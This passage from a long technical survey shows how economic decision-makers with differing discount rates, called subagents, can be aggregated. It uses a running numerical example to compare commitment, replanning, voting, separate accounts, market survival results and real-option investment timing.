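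The running example shows what happens if they don't. The two subagents have common consumption and equal weights, and the composite agent makes a binding plan on date 0. It divides today's stock among the periods in proportion to the weight on each, as a single subagent would. The weights on all periods add up to 20 for the patient subagent and 5 for the impatient one, which averages 12.5. The weight on date 0 is 1, so the composite agent consumes 1/12.5 of the stock, or 8%. On date 1 the average weight is 0.875 and the average weights from then on add up to 11.5, so it consumes 7.6% of the stock it has then. The share keeps falling towards 5%, the share the patient subagent would consume on its own.

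Without a binding plan, a composite agent with fixed weights repeats the date-0 calculation on every date and always consumes 8% of the stock. The remaining 92% grows by a factor of 1.1, so the stock grows by 1.2% a period.

| Date | Patient subagent's weight under the updating rule | Share consumed, binding plan | Stock, binding plan | Share consumed, replanning | Stock, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
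| 0 | 50% | 8.0% | 100 | 8.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 54% | 7.6% | 101 | 8.0% | 101 |
| 5 | 70% | 6.4% | 110 | 8.0% | 106 |
| 10 | 85% | 5.6% | 130 | 8.0% | 113 |
| 20 | 97% | 5.1% | 194 | 8.0% | 127 |
| 30 | 99% | 5.0% | 300 | 8.0% | 143 |

A composite agent that updates its weights follows the binding plan even though nothing forces it to. The columns for the binding plan therefore also show how consistency affects investment. By date 30, the stock is about twice as large as under replanning.

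Replanning still leaves the patient subagent some influence. The 8% is closer to its preferred 5% than to the impatient subagent's 20%, because the patient subagent has more at stake in the size of the stock. But its influence stays at its starting level.

A lone exponential subagent consumes the share 1 − β, so a single, consistent agent with β = 0.92 would also consume 8% forever. Someone who could see only the stock and the consumption could not distinguish that agent from one that replans and keeps abandoning its plans.

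The lone agent, with β = 0.92, is already following its best plan, whereas both subagents of the composite agent would like to change theirs. Suppose that on date 0 they can move a small amount of the stock out of date 1's consumption, half to date 0 and half to date 2. The gain to a subagent is proportional to (1 − β/0.92)², the square from the previous section with 0.92 in place of δ. This is 0.0011 for the patient subagent and 0.017 for the impatient one, so both want the change. For the lone agent it is zero.

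The possible gains are tiny over three dates, but not over a longer period. One binding plan gives the patient subagent a weight of one third and the impatient one two thirds. Compared with replanning, it provides more consumption on the first four dates, less from date 4 to date 26, and more on every date after that. Both subagents would agree to it at date 0, because it is as good for the patient one as a 7% increase in consumption on every date of the replanned path, and for the impatient one as an increase of just over 1%.

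The binding plan with equal weights would not get the same support. Compared with replanning, it is equivalent to about 12% more consumption for the patient subagent but about 10% less for the impatient one. The composite agent's inconsistency therefore creates a demand for commitment that a consistent agent would not have, but the subagents may still disagree about the terms.

### Planning around one's later selves

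The replanning agent described so far is naive, meaning that it always expects to carry out its latest plan. Robert Strotz suggested in 1955 that an inconsistent agent could instead foresee its later choices and choose the best plan that it would actually follow. Economists call such an agent sophisticated and model its decisions as a game between its successive selves.

In the running example, foresight changes nothing. Suppose the composite agent knows that it will consume some fixed share of the stock on every later date. Whatever that share is, a 1% larger stock on date 1 raises consumption by 1% from then on, and those dates have a total weight of 11.5, as in the binding plan. So the composite agent chooses c to maximise

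$$\ln c+11.5\,\ln(S-c)$$

and the best choice is S/12.5, or 8% again. The share its later selves consume has dropped out of the problem.

Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated agents save the same under logarithmic utility. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, extend the comparison to other utility functions and to any pattern of discounting, for an agent with a finite life. The sophisticated agent saves more than the naive one if γ is above 1 and less if it is below 1. The sophisticated agent expects its later selves to overspend, so each unit saved does less good from today's point of view, which is a reason to save less, but the distant future will also be poorer, which is a reason to save more. With logarithmic utility the two effects cancel. At γ = 2 the second effect is slightly stronger. In the running example,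 the naive agent would consume about 8.7% of the stock each period and the sophisticated one about 8.6%.

Groneck and colleagues find that the result no longer holds when the share of its wealth an agent consumes depends on how much it has, for example because its income is uncertain or it can't borrow. Today's self can then influence the share that later selves consume by changing how much it leaves them, and only a sophisticated agent will take advantage of this.

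A sophisticated agent never breaks a plan, because it makes only plans that it will keep. With logarithmic utility, however, it follows the same path as the naive agent, so it forgoes the same gains from commitment.

When consumption is private, sophisticated planning protects the impatient subagent. Jean-Pierre Drugeon and Bertrand Wigniolle studied this case in 2016. Pakhnin reports that subagents with the same utility function and equal weights consume the same amount as each other on every date. Differences in patience affect only their total consumption. Under the updating rule, the patient subagent would instead end up with nearly everything.

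Economists still use this approach. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) applies it to a firm whose shareholders discount at different rates. The paper justifies the approach by stating that any non-dictatorial collective preference that respects unanimity is generically time-inconsistent. It cites Millner and Heal in support, but they set out to refute that claim. The dividend model is time-inconsistent because its planner combines the shareholders' discount rates again at each date, so the inconsistency depends on time invariance in the way Millner and Heal describe.

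### Listening to the least satisfied subagent

Another option is to stop adding up the subagents' utilities. Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique proposed three rules for combining discount rates in 2018. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) describes one as a utilitarian sum of exponential discount functions and the other two as pessimistic, because they select the worst case among the possible weights or discount functions. Under the rule that selects the worst discount function, the composite agent judges each stream by the subagent that values it least, then chooses the stream with the highest such minimum (a maximin rule). The minimum has kinks where the subagent with the lowest valuation changes, so the rule falls outside Jackson and Yariv's theorem, which requires a smooth collective utility function.

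Pakhnin reports that the maximin rule satisfies the Pareto condition and is stationary, but it is not stationary in the full sense used so far. We can compare the subagents by converting a stream into the constant level of utility that each subagent would find equally good. For example, the composite agent might choose between 3 units of utility in every period and 20 units in the first period followed by 2 in every later period.

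| Stream | Patient (0.95) | Impatient (0.80) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Burst of 20, then 2 | 2.90 | 5.60 | 2.90 |
| Steady 3, after one period of 0 | 2.85 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Burst of 20, then 2, after one period of 0 | 2.76 | 4.48 | 2.76 |

The composite agent chooses the steady stream if both streams start now. If both start after an empty period, it chooses the burst, because the impatient subagent then values the steady stream least. When the empty period ends and the agent applies the rule again, it switches back to the steady stream, abandoning its plan. The ranking of a stream against a steady level is guaranteed to stay the same after a delay only if the agent receives that same level while it waits.

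The maximin rule's appeal lies more in how it treats the subagents. If the composite agent must consume a fixed share of the stock, the rule picks 1/11, or 9.1%, which keeps the stock and consumption constant. On a growing path, the impatient subagent has the lower value because it cares more about the early periods, when consumption is low. On a shrinking path, the patient subagent has the lower value. Neither subagent dominates under the rule, but the stock never grows.

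### Weakening the Pareto condition

The theorem's proof used a swap over three dates that both subagents wanted but an exponential composite agent refused. Some economists reply that the composite agent may be right to refuse.

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, consider a planner whose decisions affect many generations. Under the ordinary Pareto condition, the planner must follow any preference shared by everyone alive at the time of the decision. Feng and Ke require this only when every individual from every generation shares the preference, which leaves the planner more freedom because fewer preferences are unanimous.

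Seen from date 1, the swap in the previous section's example loses 2,290 units of utility and later gains 1,310. If the subagents' date-1 selves count as a later generation, both object to the swap, so a composite agent with a constant discount factor of 0.875 can refuse it without going against everyone's preferences.

An exponential planner can satisfy the weaker condition because its patience can come from caring about the subagents' later selves directly. The impatient subagent values next period at 0.80. If the composite agent also gives a weight of 0.075 to that subagent's next self, which values the same period at 1, the composite agent values next period at 0.80 + 0.075 = 0.875. Suitable weights on later selves give 0.875² for the period after that, and so on.

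The patient subagent must also have some weight, which limits how impatient the composite agent can be. Pakhnin's review states that if all subagents share a utility function, any discount factor above the least patient subagent's will do, but this works only if there is a last period. The date-0 patient subagent's contribution is multiplied by 0.95 each period, while the composite agent's total is multiplied by 0.875, so the contribution would eventually exceed the total, whatever the subagent's weight. To avoid this over a hundred periods, that weight would have to be below 0.03% of the weight on current utility. With no last period, a composite agent that gives every subagent some weight needs a discount factor of at least 0.95. Pakhnin adds that when the subagents' utility functions differ, Feng and Ke's result holds for a planner more patient than the most patient individual.

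Over a long horizon, this approach restores every form of consistency but makes the composite agent at least as patient as its most patient member. It also lets the agent overrule all its present subagents for the sake of their successors. That is easier to defend when the successors are people not yet born than when they are the same subagents a few periods later.

Billot and Qu, in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, weaken the condition differently. They argue that people can agree for conflicting reasons. In their example, Ana and Bob are deciding whether to have a child. Ana would get 1.96 units of utility from the child's early years and −2 from the later ones, while Bob would get −1.9 and then 18. Ana multiplies later utility by 0.99 and Bob by 0.1, so her total is −0.02 and his is −0.1, and both say no. Yet the equally weighted average of their utilities is positive in both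 periods, at 0.03 and 8, so a decision based on that average would be yes at any positive discount factor.

Billot and Qu call this kind of unanimity "spurious". They propose that the household respect an agreement only if it still holds when Ana and Bob swap discount factors. This agreement does not, because Ana would want the child if she had Bob's discount factor. A household that follows this impartial version of the condition averages its members' utility functions and, separately, their discount functions.

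This alone doesn't make it consistent, since an average of discount functions is still present-biased. It also doesn't help in the running example, where the subagents have the same utility function and exchanging their discount factors changes nothing. Billot and Qu get a constant discount factor that is an average of the members' own by applying the impartial condition only to streams that differ in the same two periods, and by also requiring stationarity. The two-period restriction excludes the three-date swap. The composite agent can then use 0.875 forever, but it will turn down changes that both subagents want for reasons that aren't spurious.

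### Voting on discount factors alone

Voting on whole plans leads to cycles, but a group can avoid them by limiting which plans it votes on. Nathaniel Beck proposed in 1978 that each member nominate its favourite plan and that the group vote on the nominated plans in pairs. Members with discount factors of 0.95, 0.875 and 0.80 would nominate plans to consume 5%, 12.5% and 20% of the stock each period, respectively. The 12.5% plan wins both its votes because the impatient member also prefers it to the 5% plan, and the patient member also prefers it to the 20% plan.

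Kirill Borissov, Mikhail Pakhnin and Clemens Puppe reached the same outcome in 2017 with a vote in each period, which doesn't require members to bind themselves to a plan. The outcome depends on what they vote on. If they vote on the amount to consume now and take later amounts as given, they all agree to consume everything not set aside for later periods, and any path that uses up the stock can be an equilibrium. If they vote on the share of the stock to consume, leaving more now means consuming more later, so members disagree according to their patience. With logarithmic utility, each member's preferred share today doesn't depend on the shares they expect later, for the same reason that foresight made no difference above, and the median preferred share wins every vote.

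The group is then consistent, but only by being dictatorial in Jackson and Yariv's sense, so the other members' patience makes no difference. In the three-member group, the stock shrinks by 3.75% a period, falling from 100 to 68 in ten periods. A composite agent that weighted the three members equally and replanned every period would consume 1/11 (9.1%) of the stock each period and keep it at 100. If the most patient member's discount factor rose from 0.95 to 0.99, the composite agent would consume only 2.7%, while the voters would still consume 12.5%.

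The narrow ballot also stops anyone from proposing the three-date swaps that the patient and impatient members both want. A composite agent with only two subagents has no median member, so it would need some other way to decide between 5% and 20%.

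## Models with separate accounts: why the patient end up with the capital

When consumption is private, a composite agent can avoid voting and replanning by dividing the stock once and letting each subagent manage its own part. Each subagent then decides alone and discounts exponentially, so it keeps to its plans without needing commitment. But the accounts grow at different rates, and economists have long expected the most patient subagent to end up with nearly all of the stock.

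### Ramsey's two classes

Pakhnin traces the idea to John Rae, who argued in 1834 that people with a weak desire to accumulate become poor and people with a strong one become rich. In 1907 Irving Fisher gave a more precise account of time preference and argued that differences in it drive the distribution of income and wealth.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, imagined families that live forever, each with its own constant discount rate. A family saves and raises its spending over time if its discount rate is below the interest rate, and lets its spending fall if its discount rate is above it. He assumed that a large enough income brings the greatest possible utility, which he called bliss, and that nobody can live on less than a subsistence income. Families therefore eventually reach one of these limits, and society divides into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident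 at the subsistence level". The improvident use up their capital and then borrow. Ramsey thought the simplest assumption was that they could borrow until interest payments left them just enough to live on.

Economists now use "the Ramsey conjecture" to mean the stronger claim that the most patient family ends up with all the capital. In Ramsey's own model, the thrifty class can include many families with different discount rates, because a family at bliss has no reason to save more. Without a bliss point, the most patient family keeps saving. If extra capital earns less and less, that family's saving pushes the interest rate down to its own discount rate, which is too low for other families to keep holding capital.

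### Dividing the stock

In the running example, both subagents start with a weight of one half, so they consume equal amounts on date 0. After that, each subagent's consumption is multiplied by 1.1β each period, as it would be if that subagent decided alone.

A lone subagent consumes the share 1 − β of its stock. The patient subagent therefore needs a stock of c/0.05, or 20c, to start by consuming c, and the impatient one needs c/0.20, or 5c. The total stock is 100, so 25c = 100 and c = 4. The efficient plan is equivalent to giving the patient subagent 80 and the impatient one 20, and letting each spend at its own rate.

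| Date | Patient account | Impatient account | Patient share of stock | Patient share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.7 | 10.6 | 90% | 70% |
| 10 | 124.2 | 5.6 | 96% | 85% |
| 20 | 192.9 | 1.6 | 99% | 97% |
| 30 | 299.6 | 0.4 | 99.9% | 99% |

The patient subagent needs a larger account to start with the same consumption because it spreads its spending over a longer future. Different weights would change the initial division; two accounts of 50, for example, correspond to a weight of one fifth on the patient subagent. But with any initial division, the patient account grows each period by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, relative to the other, so its share of the stock approaches 100%.

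The last column matches the patient subagent's weight under the updating rule. A composite agent that follows that rule has to remember when it started, but with separate accounts the balances already contain this information. On date 10, the patient subagent consumes 5% of 124.2 and the impatient one consumes 20% of 5.6, so the patient subagent's share of consumption is 85%, calculated without reference to date 0.

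A subagent's consumption can grow even as its share of the total shrinks. If the less patient subagent had a discount factor of 0.92, its account would grow by 1.2% a period and it would consume more every period, even as its share fell towards zero. In the running example, the impatient subagent's consumption shrinks because its discount factor of 0.80 is below 1/1.1.

*Discounting under Disagreement* (Heal and Millner, 2013) studies a group that manages a productive stock whose return falls as the stock grows. If the stock settles at a positive level, its return there equals the lowest discount rate in the group. That return is below everyone else's discount rate, so their consumption goes to zero, even if they are only slightly less patient.

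### The group's own discount rate

As the patient subagent's share grows, the group as a whole behaves more patiently. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, derive a formula for the discount rate of a group that divides its consumption efficiently. Write ρ_i for member i's discount rate and c_i for its consumption. The group's rate is

$$\rho_{\text{group}}=\frac{\sum_i \rho_i\,T_i(c_i)}{\sum_i T_i(c_i)},\qquad T_i(c)=-\frac{u_i'(c)}{u_i''(c)}$$

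T is a member's tolerance for fluctuations in its consumption, which is large when marginal utility changes little as consumption changes. Tolerant members get more weight in the formula because their consumption changes most when the group shifts resources between dates. If a patient member could not tolerate any fluctuation, it would receive a constant amount, and the group would discount at the other member's rate.

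With logarithmic utility, T(c) = c, so each member's weight is its share of consumption. In the running example, the group's rate on date 0 is halfway between 5.1% and 22.3%, or 13.7%. By date 10 the patient subagent has 85% of consumption, and the rate is 0.85 × 5.1% + 0.15 × 22.3%, or about 7.7%. The rate falls to 5.7% by date 20 and then approaches 5.1%.

Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that the group's discount rate falls over time whenever its members have constant rates and become more tolerant of fluctuations as they consume more, which economists usually assume. They model a group that receives income each period and cannot store it. Heal and Millner extend the analysis to a stock that the group can save. With logarithmic utility, the formula and its results are the same however the stock grows.

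The group's patience can also depend on its wealth. In another of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, one member has logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 5%. The other has a rate of 20% and a much stronger dislike of fluctuations (γ = 10). With equal weights, the group's initial discount rate is 19.7% if total consumption is 0.5, 10.0% if it is 1 and 6.4% if it is 2. The impatient member's marginal utility is very high when it has little, so it gets almost everything in a poor group. As total consumption rises, most of the extra goes to the patient member, and the group's rate falls towards 5%. Wealth causes the patience here, but someone comparing the rich group with the poor one might conclude that patience had made it rich.

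A group can even look more impatient than any of its members. Heal and Millner simulate a growing economy with discount rates of 2% and 4%, in which tolerance rises with the square of consumption. A single agent with the same utility function would at first need a discount rate above 4% to choose the group's total consumption. Two members who each consume half the total each have a quarter of the single agent's tolerance, or half of it together. They therefore let consumption grow more slowly than the single agent would, and an observer who assumes there is only one agent will mistake this for impatience.

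### Borrowing against wages

A subagent that has spent its capital can still live on its own income, unless it can borrow against that income. According to Pakhnin, Truman Bewley proved in 1982 that if agents can trade freely across all dates, only the most patient one consumes anything in the long run. The others borrow to consume more early on, and repaying the loans drives their later consumption to zero. In Robert Becker's 1980 model, agents cannot borrow. The less patient sell their capital and then live on their wages, and the most patient agent ends up with all the capital.

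Suppose the impatient subagent has no capital but earns a wage of 1 every period. At a return of 10%, its present and future wages are worth 11 today. If it can borrow against all of them, it treats the 11 as its stock and consumes 20% of it, or 2.2, on date 0. Its consumption then falls by 12% a period, drops below the wage on date 7 and reaches 0.61 on date 10, when the subagent owes 7.9. The debt approaches 11, the level at which the whole wage goes to interest. Without borrowing, the subagent consumes 1 in every period.

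At date 0, the impatient subagent values the loans as much as a 32% increase in its consumption on every date. The patient subagent loses nothing by lending at 10%, because its stock earns the same. Becker's outcome is therefore inefficient, and the ban on borrowing protects the impatient subagent's future only by overriding what it wants at date 0.

In both models the most patient subagents end up with the capital, but they get all the consumption only in Bewley's. In Becker's model, if wages make up 70% of income and two subagents earn the same wages, the impatient one keeps at least 35% of consumption forever.

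Intermediate borrowing rules lead to intermediate results. Frerick, Müller-Fürstenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto-Optima for a Generalized Ramsey Model*, describe a "liberal" limit under which households may borrow only what they can repay from their wages over a fixed number of periods. With a limit of five periods' wages, the impatient subagent in the example could owe up to 4.2, and its consumption would eventually settle at 0.62. Their own proposal lets members of a group owe one another money as long as the group as a whole is not in debt, as in a credit union.

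### Better returns and better beliefs

So far every account has earned the same return. If one subagent invests better than another, who ends up with the capital depends on returns as well as patience. With logarithmic utility, an account is multiplied each period by its owner's discount factor times its gross return. The patient subagent, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 10% return, sees its account grow by 4.5% a period (0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045). The impatient subagent, with a discount factor of 0.80, would need a return of about 31% to keep up (0.80 × 1.306 ≈ 1.045).

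Pham (2025), in *(Non-Monotonic) Effects of Productivity and Credit Constraints on Equilibrium Aggregate Production*, finds that several producers can share the capital indefinitely if they differ in productivity and have limited credit. A producer's holding increases with its patience, productivity, credit limit and initial capital. Credit limits matter because without them the more productive producers could borrow everyone else's capital and put it to better use.

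Returns also depend on beliefs when the future is uncertain. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, consider a market in which traders can buy claims on every possible state of the world, each paying out only if that state occurs. In their example with logarithmic utility, a trader saves the share β of its wealth and divides this among the claims in proportion to the probability it assigns to each state. If state s occurs, the trader's wealth is multiplied by βp(s)/q(s), where p(s) is the probability it assigned to s and q(s) is the price of the claim. Both traders face the same prices, so the ratio of their wealth changes by a factor of

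$$\frac{\beta_1\,p_1(s)}{\beta_2\,p_2(s)}$$

Over many periods, what matters is the average logarithm of this factor. If π(s) is the true probability of state s, trader i's survival index is

$$\ln\beta_i-\sum_s \pi(s)\ln\frac{\pi(s)}{p_i(s)}$$

The sum is the relative entropy, which measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth and is zero if they are exactly right. Blume and Easley prove that if a trader's index is below the highest in the market, the trader's consumption almost surely goes to zero.

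In the running example, the patient subagent's advantage is ln(0.95/0.80), or about 0.17. It therefore wins in the long run even if its error per period is almost 0.17 nats larger than the impatient one's. A nat is the unit of relative entropy when logarithms are natural. Suppose the two bet on a fair coin and the impatient subagent knows that it is fair. The patient one still wins in the long run if it thinks heads has a probability of 70%, but it loses at 80%, and the threshold is 77%.

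Blume and Easley note that if traders are equally patient, their shares of wealth change exactly as a Bayesian's confidence in their rival beliefs would. A difference in patience acts like extra evidence. In the coin example, it multiplies the odds in favour of the patient subagent by 1.19 each period, however the coin lands. A patient trader with false beliefs can therefore prevail, and market prices then come to reflect those beliefs. A claim that pays on heads would end up costing 70% as much as one that always pays, and a composite agent that took its probabilities from these prices would keep misjudging the coin.

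The theorem assumes that the economy's total resources have an upper limit. Without one, a subagent's willingness to let its consumption vary over time can outweigh patience. When the stock grows without uncertainty, each subagent's consumption changes by a factor of (1.1β)^(1/γ) per period. A subagent with β = 0.95 and γ = 2 raises its consumption by 2.2% a period, while one with β = 0.94 and logarithmic utility (γ = 1) raises it by 3.4%. The less patient subagent eventually has nearly all the consumption, because it is more willing to accept a low level now for a high one later.

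*Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo, 2019) relaxes another assumption by using Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate an agent's attitude to risk from its willingness to shift consumption over time. A trader who thinks assets are mispriced may then save more to profit from them, or save less because it already expects to be rich. Dindo finds that a trader with correct beliefs can vanish, and that traders with different beliefs can coexist forever, even if they have the same time and risk preferences. A trader's survival depends on how much of its wealth it saves and how it invests those savings, and its discount factor is only one influence on these choices.

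### Missing markets, insecure claims and taxes

In incomplete markets, traders cannot buy claims on every state. This leaves them fewer ways to ruin themselves, because they cannot bet on all their mistaken beliefs or sell all their future income. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, find that impatient traders with wrong beliefs can survive in such markets.

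Dominance also depends on everyone honoring old debts. The impatient subagent gladly borrows against its wage on date 0, but by date 3 it would be better off refusing to repay if the only penalty were that it could never borrow again. A lender who foresaw this would lend less, which would bring the outcome closer to Becker's.

The patient subagent's savings are vulnerable too, because the composite agent could later pool the accounts and divide them again, like the planner who returned to the twins Ada and Bertha. Heal and Millner prove that an efficient plan is renegotiation-proof, meaning that no change at a later date would benefit one member without harming another. If such a change existed, the group could have included it in the original plan. Requiring unanimous consent for any change is therefore enough to protect the accounts. By contrast, if both subagents could draw on the whole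 stock at will, each would have little reason to leave anything for the other to take.

The accounts must also last long enough for the difference in growth to matter. Ramsey considered a second case in which people care nothing for their heirs and start and end their working lives without capital. The patient save when young and spend their savings before they die, while the impatient may borrow when young and repay later. Each group's average capital then stays constant for a given interest rate. The patient hold more than the impatient, but their share doesn't keep growing across generations.

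A flat tax on returns would not stop the patient subagent's share of the capital from growing. Both accounts would earn the same lower return, and with logarithmic utility the subagents would still consume 5% and 20% of their accounts. A progressive tax, which takes a larger share of the return on larger accounts, could stop the patient account from growing once it took 47% of the return, because the rest would only just cover the subagent's spending. But the impatient subagent would need a return of 25% to maintain its account, and the stock pays only 10% before tax. A progressive tax can therefore keep capital shared only among subagents with discount factors above 1/1.1. A subagent with a factor of 0.92, for example, would keep its account steady at a tax rate of 13%. Frerick and colleagues note that Pierre-Daniel Sarte in 1997 and Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey in 1984 found variants of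 Ramsey's model in which the capital stays shared.

Redistribution can help even a very impatient subagent. If the composite agent took 5% of each account every period and divided the total equally, the patient subagent's share of the capital would settle at about 86%, assuming each kept consuming its usual fraction of its account. In practice both would probably spend more, because they could expect future payments.

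### Whether the efficient plan is acceptable

Pakhnin informally describes the efficient outcome as one in which all but the most patient "starve to death", even if the differences in patience are tiny. He concludes that Pareto optimality itself becomes problematic when people differ in patience.

Tiny differences in discount factors take a long time to matter, though. With factors of 0.95 and 0.949, the ratio between the two accounts doubles only about every 660 periods, compared with every four in the running example. How bad the outcome is also depends on what the subagents are. Consumption close to zero means death for a person, but for a motive within a person it means only that the person stops spending on it.

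The impatient subagent may have good reason to accept the plan. Suppose the alternative is to replan every period with equal weights, so that each subagent consumes 4 on date 0 and 1.2% more every period after that. Judged on date 0, both subagents do better if the stock is divided into two accounts of 50. The gain is equivalent to a 43% increase in consumption on every date for the impatient subagent, and a 15% increase for the patient one. The impatient subagent consumes 10 at the start and more than it would under equal sharing for the first seven dates, which carry 79% of the total weight in its utility, but this early spending leaves it poor later.

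The impatient subagent would reject an account of only 20, the amount it gets under equal weights, because it would start with the same consumption as under equal sharing and then fall behind. It needs at least 35 to prefer division to equal sharing, and the patient subagent needs at least 43.5. These minimums add up to 78.5, which is less than the total of 80, so some divisions are acceptable to both.

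One objection is that the subagent who consents on date 0 is not the one who has too little to consume on date 30. Heal and Millner ask why preferences on date 0 should decide what happens on every later date. The objection has more force if discounting is a mistake. HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise* recounts that Arthur Pigou considered time preference a personal weakness that should play no part in judging what is best for society, and that Ramsey blamed it on a weak imagination. On Ramsey's view, the impatient subagent consents because it fails to imagine its later ruin.

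But this argument applies too broadly. If impatience is an error, the composite agent should disregard it everywhere, including in the many decisions where the impatient subagent wants to spend and the patient one wants to invest. The impatient subagent's later selves would gain, but its present preferences would have no influence. If its impatience is instead a legitimate preference, its consent on date 0 is hard to dismiss.

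A similar question arises when traders disagree about facts. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare criterion for comparing free and restricted markets when traders have different beliefs, and describes circumstances that favour restrictions such as borrowing limits or transaction costs. Restrictions are easier to justify on these grounds than on grounds of patience, because when two traders assign different probabilities to the same event, at least one is trading on an error, whereas subagents with different discount factors may not be wrong about anything.

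A minimum level of consumption is a compromise between respecting the impatient subagent's consent and protecting its future. Suppose this subagent has an account of 20 and must never consume less than 1. It would start by consuming 3.5 instead of 4, reach the minimum on date 10, and stay there forever. By its own preferences on date 0, this is as bad as losing about 7% of its consumption on every date. It would still refuse if given the choice, so a composite agent that imposes the minimum violates the Pareto condition. But the loss is small in return for a guarantee that the subagent never starves, and the patient subagent loses nothing because its account is untouched.

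## Models of investment timing and payouts in groups with mixed discount rates

Separate accounts don't help when the asset cannot be divided. The joint owners of an oil field must agree on one date to start drilling, and a firm's shareholders all receive their dividends on the same day. Financial mathematicians have studied these decisions for groups with mixed discount rates, mostly by giving each member a fixed weight and asking when the group will act.

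### Weighted discount functions

Ebert, Wei and Zhou (2020), in *Weighted discounting*, start from a general form of the weighted sum. If F is the distribution of discount rates in the group, with each member counted by weight, the group's discount function is

$$h(t)=\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,dF(r)$$

With two equally weighted members, this is the average of 0.95^t and 0.80^t from the running example. Wei's thesis, *Weighted Discounting, Time Inconsistent Stopping and Their Applications* (2016), works out the theory in full and shows that this form covers nearly every commonly used discount function, not only the hyperbolic one derived earlier.

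A single agent that discounts at the subagents' mean rate, 13.7%, gives utility ten and thirty periods ahead weights of 0.254 and 0.016, compared with the composite agent's 0.353 and 0.108. The composite agent's weights are higher because e^{−rt} is a convex function of r, so lowering one rate adds more weight than raising another by the same amount removes. Spreading the rates around a fixed mean therefore makes the group discount every future date less.

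Economists disagree enough about discount rates for the effect to be large. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (Deng, Yu and Zhang, 2023) cites Martin Weitzman's 2001 survey of economists, whose recommended rates for long-term projects had a mean of 3.96% a year and a standard deviation of 2.94%. If those rates follow a gamma distribution, a benefit a century away has an average weight of about 12%, compared with 1.9% at the mean rate.

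Wei turns this into a measure of diversity. One group is more diverse than another if its rates are more dispersed in the sense of infinite-order stochastic dominance, which Wei proves is equivalent to its discount function being at least as high at every date. The term "diverse" is a little misleading, because a lower mean rate also raises the discount function. For example, a lone agent with a rate of 5% counts as more diverse than one with a rate of 8%. The results are informative about disagreement only when the mean is held fixed.

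### Waiting for a project to be worth more

Suppose the group can pay 100 once, at any time, to receive a project worth X. X fluctuates randomly, growing by 1% a period on average with a volatility of 20%, as in one of Wei's illustrations. Economists call this a real option because the right to invest later is valuable in the same way as a financial option. The group waits until X reaches a threshold x* and then invests, making a profit of x* − 100.

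Waiting has a different cost for each subagent. To a subagent with discount rate r, a unit of money that arrives when the project's value first rises from x to x* is worth (x/x*)^{μ(r)} today, where μ(r) is the positive solution of

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\mu^2+\left(b-\tfrac12\sigma^2\right)\mu-r=0$$

Here b is the growth rate and σ is the volatility. The exponent is 1.87 for the patient subagent and 3.60 for the impatient one, so a dollar that arrives when the project first doubles in value is worth 27 cents today to the patient subagent and 8 cents to the impatient one.

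Let A be the weighted average of the exponents. Just below the threshold, each extra unit of project value raises the group's value of waiting by A(x* − 100)/x*, while it raises the profit from investing at once by exactly 1. If the first number were larger than 1, the group would do better to invest slightly before the threshold. If it were smaller, the group would gain by waiting a moment longer at the threshold, since it could benefit from a rise and still invest after a fall. The two must therefore be equal, a condition known as smooth pasting, which gives

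$$x^*=\frac{A}{A-1}\times 100$$

| Who decides | A | Invests when the project is worth | Chance of ever investing, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient subagent alone | 1.87 | 215 | 68% |
| Both, equally weighted | 2.74 | 158 | 80% |
| One agent with the mean rate | 2.88 | 153 | 81% |
| Impatient subagent alone | 3.60 | 138 | 85% |

The mixed group waits longer than an agent with the mean rate because μ is concave in r, so spreading the rates lowers A. Ebert and colleagues' main result is that greater diversity in discount rates delays investment in this way. They add that the delay amounts to taking more risk. For example, when the project is worth 153, the mixed group turns down a certain profit of 53 in the hope of 58, although the value may fall and never recover.

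In this model, the group pays the cost and receives the whole value of the project at the same moment, so "investing" means cashing in. The impatient subagent wants to take the money at 138, while the patient one wants to hold out for 215. The delay therefore comes from the patient subagent, and it doesn't mean that disagreement makes the group put off saving and consume instead.

A small but very patient minority delays the group further. Wei compares groups with a mean rate of 5.25%. For a project with no growth, a single agent with that rate waits for a value of 184. Two equally weighted members with rates of 3% and 7.5% wait for 186. If a member with a rate of 0.75% has a fifth of the weight and one with a rate of 6.37% has the rest, they wait for 188, although the standard deviation of the rates is the same. (Wei's own figure uses growth of 1% a period, which breaks the model's requirement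 that the project grow more slowly than every member discounts.)

### Today's group and its later selves

If the group could bind itself when the project is worth 100, it would choose a fixed threshold of 174 instead of these thresholds. At that point, the impatient subagent discounts the eventual profit so heavily that the patient one's interests count for more. But when the project's value reaches 158, the group weights its members equally again. It then values waiting for 174 at 56.7 and investing immediately at 57.6, so it invests.

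Wei therefore treats the decision as a game between the group and its later selves, as in the earlier discussion of sophisticated planners. A stopping rule is an equilibrium if no self gains by departing from it for a very short time when all later selves follow it. In the example, the equilibrium threshold is 158. At a project value of 100, the group values the equilibrium at 17.9 and a binding commitment to a threshold of 174 at 18.2. The patient subagent would gain from the commitment (26.3 instead of 24.6) but the impatient one would lose (10.1 instead of 11.2), so they would not agree to it.

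Deng and colleagues use a looser definition of equilibrium, under which today's group compares only stopping now with waiting until a later self stops. They find equilibria by starting with any stopping rule, adding every situation in which stopping at once beats following the rule, and repeating until nothing changes. This produces many equilibria. Stopping immediately in every situation is always one of them, because a group that expects its next self to stop gains nothing by waiting an instant. In the running example, any threshold from 100 to 158 is an equilibrium under this definition, and 158 is the best of them at every project value.

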